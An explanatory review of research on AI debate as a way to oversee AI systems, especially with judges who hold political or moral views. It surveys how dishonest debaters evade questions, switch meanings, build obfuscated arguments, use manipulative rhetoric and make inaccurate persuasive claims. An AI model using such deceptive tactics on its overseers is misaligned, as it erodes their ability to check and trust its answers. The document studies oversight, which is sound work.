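# Does AI debate need cooperative participants to reach the truth on value-laden questions?

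## Debates before judges with no stake in the answer

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person who knows less than they do, decides which answer is right. The hope is that each system will expose the other's false claims, so that the judge can recognise a true answer without having to work it out alone. On political and moral questions, however, judges often have a side of their own. Whether debate still leads them to well-founded answers may depend on judges who are willing to change their minds, debaters who seek the truth, or both.

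The earliest tests used physics puzzles and questions about the plots of old science-fiction stories and, later, computer code. Almost nobody takes sides on such questions, so a judge's only reason to prefer an answer was that it seemed right. The results serve as a baseline for political and moral questions, because a procedure that misleads neutral judges is unlikely to correct the errors of partisan judges.

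### Human debaters at OpenAI

In 2019 language models could not yet argue well enough to play the debate game proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), so a team at OpenAI had people play it instead. In the setup described in *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), one debater argued honestly for the correct answer, another defended a clearly worse answer, and a judge who knew less than either had at most ten minutes to read the exchange and choose. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but a firm grasp of concepts. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

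The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time. It had first planned to compare debate statistically with simpler ways of informing a judge, but the theory behind debate depends on honesty having a systematic advantage, and beating a baseline by a few points would not show one. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them or replied with questions of their own, and the judge lost track of which objections still stood. They often broke the problem down in a misleading way at the start, so that each of their later claims could be true and the conclusion still wrong.

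The team then had each debater state a few short claims. The opponent objected to some of them, and each later round dealt with a single contested objection, until the dispute was small enough for the judge to settle. This exposed a new problem, ambiguity. In one debate the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but no overflow follows. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, an increase would cause an overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning the latest objection did not refute, and an honest opponent limited to 250 characters could not reliably show the judge the switch.

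The remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question copies of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, and these copies know nothing of what came later. If they answer consistently, the dishonest side is committed to one meaning, and the honest debater can attack the step that this meaning makes false. If they answer inconsistently, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge. AI systems are easy to copy, but human players had to imitate the copying, for example by returning to the earlier round and replaying the debate from there, which worked only if both opponents played in good faith. Barnes and colleagues hoped that cross-examination would give AI debaters the right incentives without relying on good faith, but they thought some dishonest strategy might still defeat it, probably one that mixed evasion with inconsistency.

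A harder problem remained. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, described it in December 2020 and called it the obfuscated argument. Their simplest example uses a very large number that is known to be composite but whose factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks some value X, and asserts that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that one of these assertions is false, but would have to search for the factors to say which. Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate, but they found that they could build comparable arguments, long and with a flaw that neither side could locate, for all of the physics questions they were studying. The judge then sees one debater insisting that there must be an error somewhere and the other replying that every step anyone has checked was sound.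 An honest debater with a long, correct argument is in the same position as the second. Theorists have worked on the problem since. In the formulation by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the dishonest debater has a strategy that takes little computation but leaves its opponent with a problem to solve.

### Hiding the passage from the judge

When debates were about physics, it was hard to tell why a given one had failed. To control the judge's ignorance more easily, a group at New York University held debates about texts that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The texts and questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words.

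The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers argue for a correct and an incorrect answer, each with up to three short extracts from the story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story and saw either the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the extracts but no arguments. In a later survey, about a quarter of respondents said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

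Neither writer in that experiment could reply to the other, which might have explained the failure. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges chose correctly 72% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 75% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in both experiments the judges could briefly open the story. They could use an extract to find the relevant passage, which may have left little for an argument to add.

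In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read the story, except for short quotations that the debaters revealed. Most of the debaters were undergraduates from the university's debating team. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. Judges were correct 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy (p = 0.04), against an estimated ceiling of 92.5%.

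The scoring shows how this design secured a judge who wanted the truth. Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and *t* the number of times they asked for another round. Leaving the rounds aside, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. One who gives 95% to the right answer scores about −0.07, and one who gives 95% to the wrong answer about −4.3. Over many debates the best policy is to report what one actually believes. The debaters' score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their own side, whichever side that was, so they had every incentive to win and none to concede. The gain from debate here did not depend on cooperative debaters, who would aim at the right answer and concede when they were wrong.

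Debate's advantage over consultancy did depend on skilled debaters. When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% with consultancy, no detectable difference. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and seldom engaged with its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who answered correctly 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges in 40% of cases.

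Within a few months, AI debaters had caught up. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question and gave the debaters three rounds. The strongest model, GPT-4-Turbo, drafted each argument sixteen times and submitted the most persuasive draft.

| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
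| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge with access to the whole story reached about 92% accuracy. More persuasive debaters also led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasive skill helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

Verified quotations explain much of this. A program marked a quotation as verified only if its words matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. A debater with the right answer can quote many lines that fit together. The opponent has to quote lines out of context, and the honest side can then quote the context. Without quotations, a dishonest debater can invent a rival plot, and a judge who has never seen the story has no basis for rejecting it. Khan and colleagues tested this with an AI judge, whose accuracy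 fell when debaters could only argue. Its accuracy was highest when they could only quote, higher than when they could do both. This agrees with the first Parrish experiment. The evidence helped judges, while the prose around it gave the wrong side room to mislead them.

The contest may also matter during training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares models trained to debate with models trained for double consultancy, in which two advisers argue for different answers without replying to each other. In one version the debaters had a single turn and could not reply, so judges saw the same format in both cases. Judges still reached more accurate verdicts with the models trained to debate. Competing against an opponent seems to have taught these models to argue in ways that help a judge, even though they were trained only to win.

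### Missing information and missing skill

A judge who has not read a story has an information gap, and the question becomes easy once the judge sees the right page. Quotations don't close a skill gap, where the judge has every relevant fact but cannot follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their result covered only the information gap. The distinction matters for scalable oversight, the checking of AI systems by people or weaker systems, because future systems will probably exceed their supervisors in reasoning as well as in what they have read.

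In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and four models of varying strength as judges. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, throughout. They noted that this is a low bar because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Debate also beat the harder baseline of a judge answering alone when the judge could not see the source article, for every judge but the weakest. On mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge, where judge and debaters saw the same material, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant gain. The weakest judge did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

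Kenton and colleagues also tested an AI system that defended the answer it would itself have given, as a more cooperative debater might. Arguing alone as a consultant, the system persuaded judges about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, judges did slightly worse if the system had chosen correctly but much better if it had chosen wrongly.

By 2026, results for debate with judges less skilled than the debaters had become more favourable, but only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Neither had to defend an answer it had assessed as false. The weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the exchange, then labelled the solution correct or incorrect.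 The study scored the judge using macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and on incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points, compared with a proposer arguing alone, for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. Neither was true in the other two pairs. A review of correct verdicts by one of the unsuccessful judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, found that it had verified the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, it summarised what the critic said instead of testing it, and verified the solution itself in only 16–31% of cases.

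Five pairs is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues present the two conditions as a hypothesis. If it holds, a perfectly neutral judge can still make debate fail by taking an expert's word. Their results also cast doubt on how much of the benefit comes from debate itself, since a single critique produced nearly all of the gain and further rebuttals added nothing. Results for other recent judges are just as uneven. Among AI judges not selected for their prior beliefs, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a rise from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and a fall from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

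Even human judges with no stake in the answer can be swayed by manipulative arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 participants read one AI debate about which of two suspects was guilty. They had no stake in either suspect and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style while the evidence stayed the same. It was long-winded, used a lot of jargon, relied on logical fallacies, or made a point early to anchor the reader. Verdicts moved towards the manipulating side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. They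 also could not establish an effect for any single style.

### What a value-laden question takes away

All of these experiments had an answer key, which let the researchers count errors and, in several of them, reward judges for accuracy. The answer to a value-laden question, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, depends at least partly on what is good, right or fair. Such a question has no answer key, so if a debate changes a judge's verdict, there is nothing to check it against to see whether the verdict improved or the judge was merely persuaded. Michael and colleagues had a mild form of this problem even with their stories, because some questions were ambiguous and judges had to guess which answer the question writer had in mind. They noted that in real use, judges have to resolve such ambiguity according to their own situation, values and goals, and a debater could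 exploit that by talking a judge into a framing that works against the judge's interests.

Checkable text also helps less on value-laden questions. Debaters on the car ban could quote traffic counts and air measurements, and verified quotations would constrain them much as they do in debates about a story. But no quotation can settle how much a shopkeeper's lost trade should count against a child's asthma. On that part of the question, the judge has only the debaters' arguments, the condition in which Khan and colleagues' AI judge did worse.

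Michael and colleagues ran debates about the plots of obscure science-fiction stories, on which judges had no prior convictions. In 91% of the debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. A voter asked about immigration or abortion starts far from the middle and may have something to lose by changing their mind. The researchers listed political and ethical issues, and judges with strong existing views, among the conditions they had not tested.

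## How people judge arguments about their own politics

Political psychologists were studying how people with strong views judge arguments long before anyone proposed AI debate. They usually give people arguments or evidence on both sides of an issue, then record how good each argument seemed to them and whether their opinions changed. Much of the disagreement in the field comes from treating ratings of the arguments as a measure of opinion change.

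### The case for pessimism

In motivated reasoning, a person works towards the conclusion they would like to be true. Researchers most often cite Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 experiment on capital punishment, which Guess and Coppock (2020) describe and later repeated. The original team surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. For each study, one card gave the result and a second described the methods and criticisms of them. The students then rated how convincing the study was and how far it had changed their views, on scales from −8 to 8.

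Supporters of capital punishment rated the pro-deterrence study 1.4 for convincingness and the other study −1.8, while opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. After reading both, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. The same mixed evidence seemed to have increased the disagreement between the two groups. Psychologists call the lopsided ratings biased assimilation and the increased disagreement attitude polarization.

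*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their prior beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found the same with balanced sets of arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants argued against the points they disagreed with and uncritically accepted those they agreed with. Their attitudes also hardened, especially among people who felt most strongly and knew most about politics. A debate judge who reads this way supplies extra rebuttals only to the arguments they disagree with.

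The finding about knowledgeable participants suggested that intelligence might make the problem worse. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) tested two explanations for why public disputes over risks persist despite good evidence. One is that people lack the knowledge and skill to follow the evidence. The other, identity-protective cognition, is that they use their skill to defend their group's position. Participants saw a small table of results that is easy to misread, because the right answer depends on comparing proportions and the raw counts suggest the opposite. Some were told the table came from a trial of a skin cream, others from a study of a gun ban. More numerate participants did better on the skin cream version. On the gun ban version, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate.

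Other researchers have had trouble reproducing that last result. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning, but it was no stronger among more numerate people. Kahan objected, in an email that Gelman (2018) published on his blog, that their study differed from his in sample size and in how widely its participants varied in numeracy and ideology. He thought it misleading to call this a failed replication. The objection is reasonable, since showing that a bias grows with another trait takes a large and varied sample. But the negative results have continued. The philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several studies that did not find the effect, including a modified version on immigration that Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran with 746 Western Europeans, a separate team's *A preregistered replication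 of motivated numeracy* (2021), and a 2023 experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues that took the complaints about earlier replications into account. The evidence that people read political data in line with their allegiance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that ability makes this worse. If that is right, choosing more capable judges for a political debate should at least do no harm.

### Opposed partisans who move the same way

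Guess and Coppock gave the 1979 materials, lightly updated, to 118 people online. When they analysed the answers as Lord, Ross and Lepper had, they got the same results. Supporters of capital punishment reported moving 2.6 points in favour of it, and opponents 3.1 points against. But Guess and Coppock think the original conclusion was wrong, for two reasons.

The first reason is that the students estimated their own change of mind. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment in several forms and found polarization in people's reported changes. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead measured attitudes before and after the reading has found any. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens after mixed evidence, but infrequently. The second reason is that every student in 1979 read both studies,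 so there was no comparison group to show the effect of either one.

The replication was part of a larger project. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), Guess and Coppock randomly assigned the evidence each person saw and compared people who had started with the same opinion. "Backlash" would mean that evidence for a policy made its opponents more opposed, or that evidence against it made its supporters more supportive.

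In one experiment on the minimum wage, about 1,170 American online workers each watched two short videos and then said what the federal minimum wage, $7.25 an hour at the time, should be. The table shows how far two videos on the same side shifted their answers, compared with one video from each side.

| Viewer's earlier position | Two videos for a higher minimum wage | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
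| Opponents | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| Moderates | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

All three groups moved in the direction of the videos, though by different amounts, and the increase among opponents was only marginally significant. The gun control experiment had a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans and took place about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Opinions barely moved, and the clearest effect was among gun control supporters, whose support for stricter laws fell by about 8 percentage points in response to evidence against gun control. Over all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide individuals who moved in the opposite direction.

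Their third experiment, on capital punishment, bears most directly on value-laden questions. Nearly 700 supporters and opponents each read two reports, which both supported a deterrent effect, both counted against one, or were mixed or inconclusive. Reading two favourable reports instead of two unfavourable ones raised belief that capital punishment reduces crime by about one point on a seven-point scale in both camps. Support for capital punishment moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.22 among opponents. One natural reading is that many opponents object to executions whether or not they deter anybody. Deterrence would then not be their crux, the point on which their disagreement turns, because changing their minds about it would not change their verdict on the policy.

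Coppock has since argued that such parallel movement is the normal case. A draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2019) describes a study of about 1,000 online workers and a separate sample of policy professionals, in which people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul calling for a flat income tax. On a seven-point scale, Democrats and Republicans began more than a point apart among the online workers and about 2.5 points apart among the professionals. The article increased support for the tax by between half a point and one point in each party in both samples. A typical effect in this literature is about five percentage points, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days. People often dislike an argument and the person making it but still move a little towards its conclusion, including when the argument is false.

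Coppock's claim covers arguments and evidence but not group cues, which are signals of which side one's own people are on and can push partisans in opposite directions. In real politics, people encounter both together. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this combination with 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that the leader of their party, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded the other participants. Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, describes partisans as treating the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combining them. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky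 and Rand (2023)*, re-ran the analysis and confirmed the result. However, the participants saw only the leader's position, without the supporting talking points that partisan media would normally provide.

Arguments do backfire in at least one case, when they are contentious and vitriolic. *Confronting Core Issues* describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments against each participant's position on the issue they cared about most, and only arguments with that tone polarized people. If the same holds for debates, a debater who attacks the judge's side with contempt may strengthen the judge's attachment to it, and rules about tone would affect the result.

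Five political scientists discussed the limits of Coppock's book in Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*. John Sides pointed out that survey experiments make people read what they might otherwise avoid, while public opinion on many real issues has become more polarized. This objection is weaker for AI debate, because a judge also has to read both sides. Diana Mutz asked how people could ever reach agreement if their views move in parallel, and this problem does apply to AI debate. If a judge thinks an answer is 85% likely to be right and a good argument against it lowers that to 80%, the judge has learned something but will still give the same verdict. Only judges who started near 50% will change their verdict. James Druckman thought that evidence could bring people together on facts, but not on policies where their values differ.

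### Bias or a different starting point

Impartial readers can produce the same lopsided ratings as biased ones. Suppose that good studies of deterrence reach the right answer 90% of the time, that poor studies do no better than a coin toss, and that half of all studies are good. Two people accept all this. One is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, the other only 10% sure, and both now read a study that found no deterrence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* once evidence *E* has come in:

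P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) P(not *H*)]

The first reader would expect a good study to have only an 18% chance of finding no deterrence (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and a poor one to have a 50% chance. After seeing the result, this reader's estimate of the probability that the study is good therefore drops from 50% to about 26%, while the second reader's rises to about 62%. They will disagree about whether the study is sound, though neither has made a mistake. Both also become less confident that the death penalty deters murder, the first going from 90% to 79% and the second from 10% to just under 5%. Guess and Coppock found this same pattern of opposed ratings and beliefs moving in the same direction.

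Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. In their model, as Coppock explains it, some people have background information that changes how they interpret a new finding.

Coppock concludes from this that any change of opinion is consistent with Bayes' rule. The rule puts no limit on what people believe at the start, or on how probable they think a given finding would be if the hypothesis were true or false. Coppock's example is a climate sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that climate change is real. The sceptic also thinks that scientists would report warming with probability 0.99 if it were real and 0.98 if it were not. On reading such a report, the sceptic moves from 1% to 1.01%. An honest debater could hardly persuade this judge, who applies Bayes' rule correctly but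 distrusts scientists too much for their reports to count as evidence.

Ratings of arguments therefore cannot distinguish bias from different prior beliefs. Randomly assigning the evidence shows which way it moves people, but not why. Druckman made this point against Coppock, whose experiments neither measured people's motives nor changed them. In the same discussion, Andrew Little suggested that motivated reasoning usually weakens the effect of evidence without reversing it. If so, the two sides could move in parallel despite a fair amount of bias, and that bias might explain why they do not converge. Kahan's design comes closer to a test because it changes the topic and keeps the numbers the same. But people have prior beliefs about guns that they lack about skin creams, and someone with good reason to think a ban works may sensibly check a table more carefully if it suggests otherwise.

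A better test changes people's motives without changing their information. Several experiments that Coppock reviews paid people for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and accuracy rose. Loyalty may have caused some of the wrong answers, although people may also just try harder for money. Another test measures each part of Bayes' rule separately. Coppock describes a language game in which one group gave their prior beliefs, a second judged how likely a speaker was to use a given word, and a third gave their conclusions. The third group's answers came very close to what Bayes' rule predicted from the other two. A political version could ask both camps, before they saw a finding about a policy, how likely that finding would be if the policy worked and if it did not. If people then changed their minds less than their own answers implied, different prior beliefs would not explain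 it.

The payment method's counterpart in debate is Michael and colleagues' scoring rule. A judge in a debate about the death penalty could earn money for correctly estimating its effect on the murder rate, but no one could calculate a payment for a correct view of whether the state may execute people.

### Votes in online debates

In most of these experiments, people read arguments that the researchers had chosen, with no live debate between the two sides. The website Debate.org was closer to the format of AI debate. Two users argued for and against a claim, usually over three or more rounds, and other users voted. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 of its debates and 198,759 votes. They selected the political debates between a liberal and a conservative, and tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative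 voter would give more points.

| Information used for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Which side, for or against, won more often | 50.9% |
| The debaters' language | 59.6% |
| Whether voter and debater shared an ideology | 80.4% |
| Ideology and language together | 81.8% |

When Durmus and Cardie already knew a voter's ideology, analyzing the language of the debate improved the accuracy of their vote predictions by little more than one percentage point. This is discouraging, because voters awarded points for conduct, spelling and the reliability of sources as well as for convincing arguments, and a voter can judge some of those without taking a side.

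The figures overstate how little the arguments mattered. A prediction from language alone must be the same for every voter in a debate, so it could not have been right more than about 75% of the time. The language features Durmus and Cardie used were also superficial. They included rhetorical questions, politeness, links and exclamation marks, and none of them measured whether an argument was good. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to estimate how strong the speakers' arguments were. In 118 Oxford-style debates, style alone predicted the audience's choice of winner 66% of the time, and style and content together predicted it 74% of the time. However, they were predicting the verdict of a whole audience, in which opposed allegiances can partly cancel out.

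Voters on Debate.org could also see the debaters' politics on their profiles, so some may have been swayed more by shared politics than by the arguments. AI debaters have no party membership to display, but a judge will still usually recognise which of two answers their own side favours.

The result was different for religious debates, where Durmus and Cardie looked only at voters who had changed their position on the claim and tried to predict which debater had persuaded them. Predictions based on shared religious outlook were right 65.4% of the time, as were predictions based on the debaters' language, compared with 56.1% for always choosing the side that won more often. Allegiance seems to predict whom people declare the winner better than it predicts which way they change their minds. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests differed in subject as well as method, but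 it fits the experiments in which people disliked an argument and still moved towards its position.

### What makes an AI persuasive

If arguments can change partisans' minds, a debater that wins by changing them has a reason to learn which arguments work best. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this. Between December 2024 and May 2025, it enrolled 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group. They also had an AI system check 466,769 factual claims the models had made, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

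Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. They shifted opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given the basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

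About 81% of the claims were accurate overall, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time under other instructions. How developers trained a model after its initial training also affected its accuracy.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
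|---|---|---|
| Selecting the reply that a second model predicted would persuade most (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people who began by disagreeing by 26.5 points, far more than the newspaper articles and videos in the earlier experiments did. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

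The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were also not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. This suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims, though not an inevitable one. Among models with identical later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

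A debater that developers train by rewarding it for winning the judge's verdict is under similar pressure. In Khan and colleagues' debates, greater persuasiveness helped the judges, but each debater faced an opponent and a program checked quotations against the story. The models in the British experiment faced neither, which makes it more like consultancy. A political debate would have an opponent but no story to check claims against. The honest side might face 22 claims, six or seven of them false, and would have to find and refute the false ones and make its own case before the judge lost patience.

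During training, a fact-checking system could lower a debater's reward for each false claim. Since fabrication did not make debaters more persuasive, this penalty might put an honest debater at very little disadvantage. It would apply only to the factual part of the dispute, so a debater could still win by choosing accurate claims that favour one set of values.

A judge's allegiance also affects the reward. If verdicts follow ideology as closely as they did on Debate.org, a debater will often win or lose because of the answer it had to defend. If judges come from both camps and answers are assigned at random, these wins and losses roughly cancel out over many debates, and the debater can still learn, though slowly, from the smaller effect of its arguments. If most judges come from one camp, the debater learns which arguments that camp likes, and the winning answers will tend to be the ones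 that camp already held.

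## COVID-19 claims before believers and sceptics

Americans argued bitterly about masks, vaccines and lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic, and scientists could check many of the factual claims involved. Such claims suit an experiment on AI debate because judges already favour a side, but researchers can still check whether their verdicts are correct. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked judges from both sides to assess these claims. The study is one of the closest tests so far of debate before judges who already favour a side.

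### Recruiting the two camps

The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and chose 68 of them as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had labelled true or false by consulting scientific articles. GPT-4o filtered out claims that were vague, out of date or easy to guess from their wording, and the researchers then reviewed the rest by hand. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients with COVID-19. Another was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge received claims on subjects that had come up in their survey.

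At the start of each session, the judge called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then either read a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or consulted a single copy, which argued for an answer assigned at random. Both formats lasted three rounds. The judge could ask questions and comment after each round, and then answered again at the end. The AI systems could cite web pages from a pool of reliable sources and misinformation that the researchers had assembled. Judges had to rely on what the systems told them about those pages.

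The researchers told both the debaters and the consultants that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty", and never asked the debaters to cooperate. After discarding incomplete and suspiciously quick sessions, they had 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

### Equal gains from debate, unequal harm from consultancy

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead |
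|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The lead was statistically significant for all judges together and for mainstream judges (both p < 0.01). For sceptics, the main text gives a non-significant p = 0.2, but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because with about 220 sessions in each format, a difference of 4.7 points has a standard error of roughly 4.5 points.

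Debate raised judges' accuracy by about seven points in both camps. Rahman and colleagues stress that its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, but this is because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by 5.

Even that difference between the camps is uncertain. Each person judged several claims, so the researchers fitted regression models that allowed for some people being better judges than others. In consultancy, a mainstream judge's odds of being right were 0.70 times a sceptic's (95% interval 0.42 to 1.10), after controlling for political stance and experience with language models. In debate the ratio was 1.10 (0.71 to 1.71). In a third model, the effect of outlook did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.13). Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalise the two camps. These figures are consistent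 with that, but also with a fairly large remaining gap in either direction.

The regressions are even less informative about party politics. Political stance appears only in the consultancy model, as a control, and the paper does not report its coefficient. For debates, the researchers replaced political stance with whether the judge lived in a city, a suburb or the country, so the regressions do not show whether conservatives and liberals responded differently to the debates.

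Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence, read as a probability, and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. The direction of these changes is more informative than the absolute scores, because some judges did not use the scale as a probability. In one published transcript, a judge answered "true" with a confidence of 20, which as a probability would mean that "false" was more likely.

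Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by 20 points with a consultant and by about 10 with a debate. Hearing an opponent seems to have limited this rise, even though it did not change their minds.

### What the opponent prevented

Final accuracy reflects both the wrong answers that judges corrected and the right answers that they abandoned. The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate how many there were of each.

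| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges: wrong answers corrected | 36 of 83 | 35 of 83 |
| Mainstream judges: right answers given up | 20 of 149 | 52 of 144 |
| Sceptics: wrong answers corrected | 38 of 82 | 44 of 90 |
| Sceptics: right answers given up | 23 of 134 | 33 of 131 |

Judges corrected 74 wrong answers after debates and 79 after consultancies. Debate's advantage was that judges gave up fewer right answers, 43 compared with 85 after consultancies. In 71 of those 85 cases, the consultant had been arguing for the wrong answer. Mainstream judges gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Among sceptics, the two formats produced statistically similar patterns of change.

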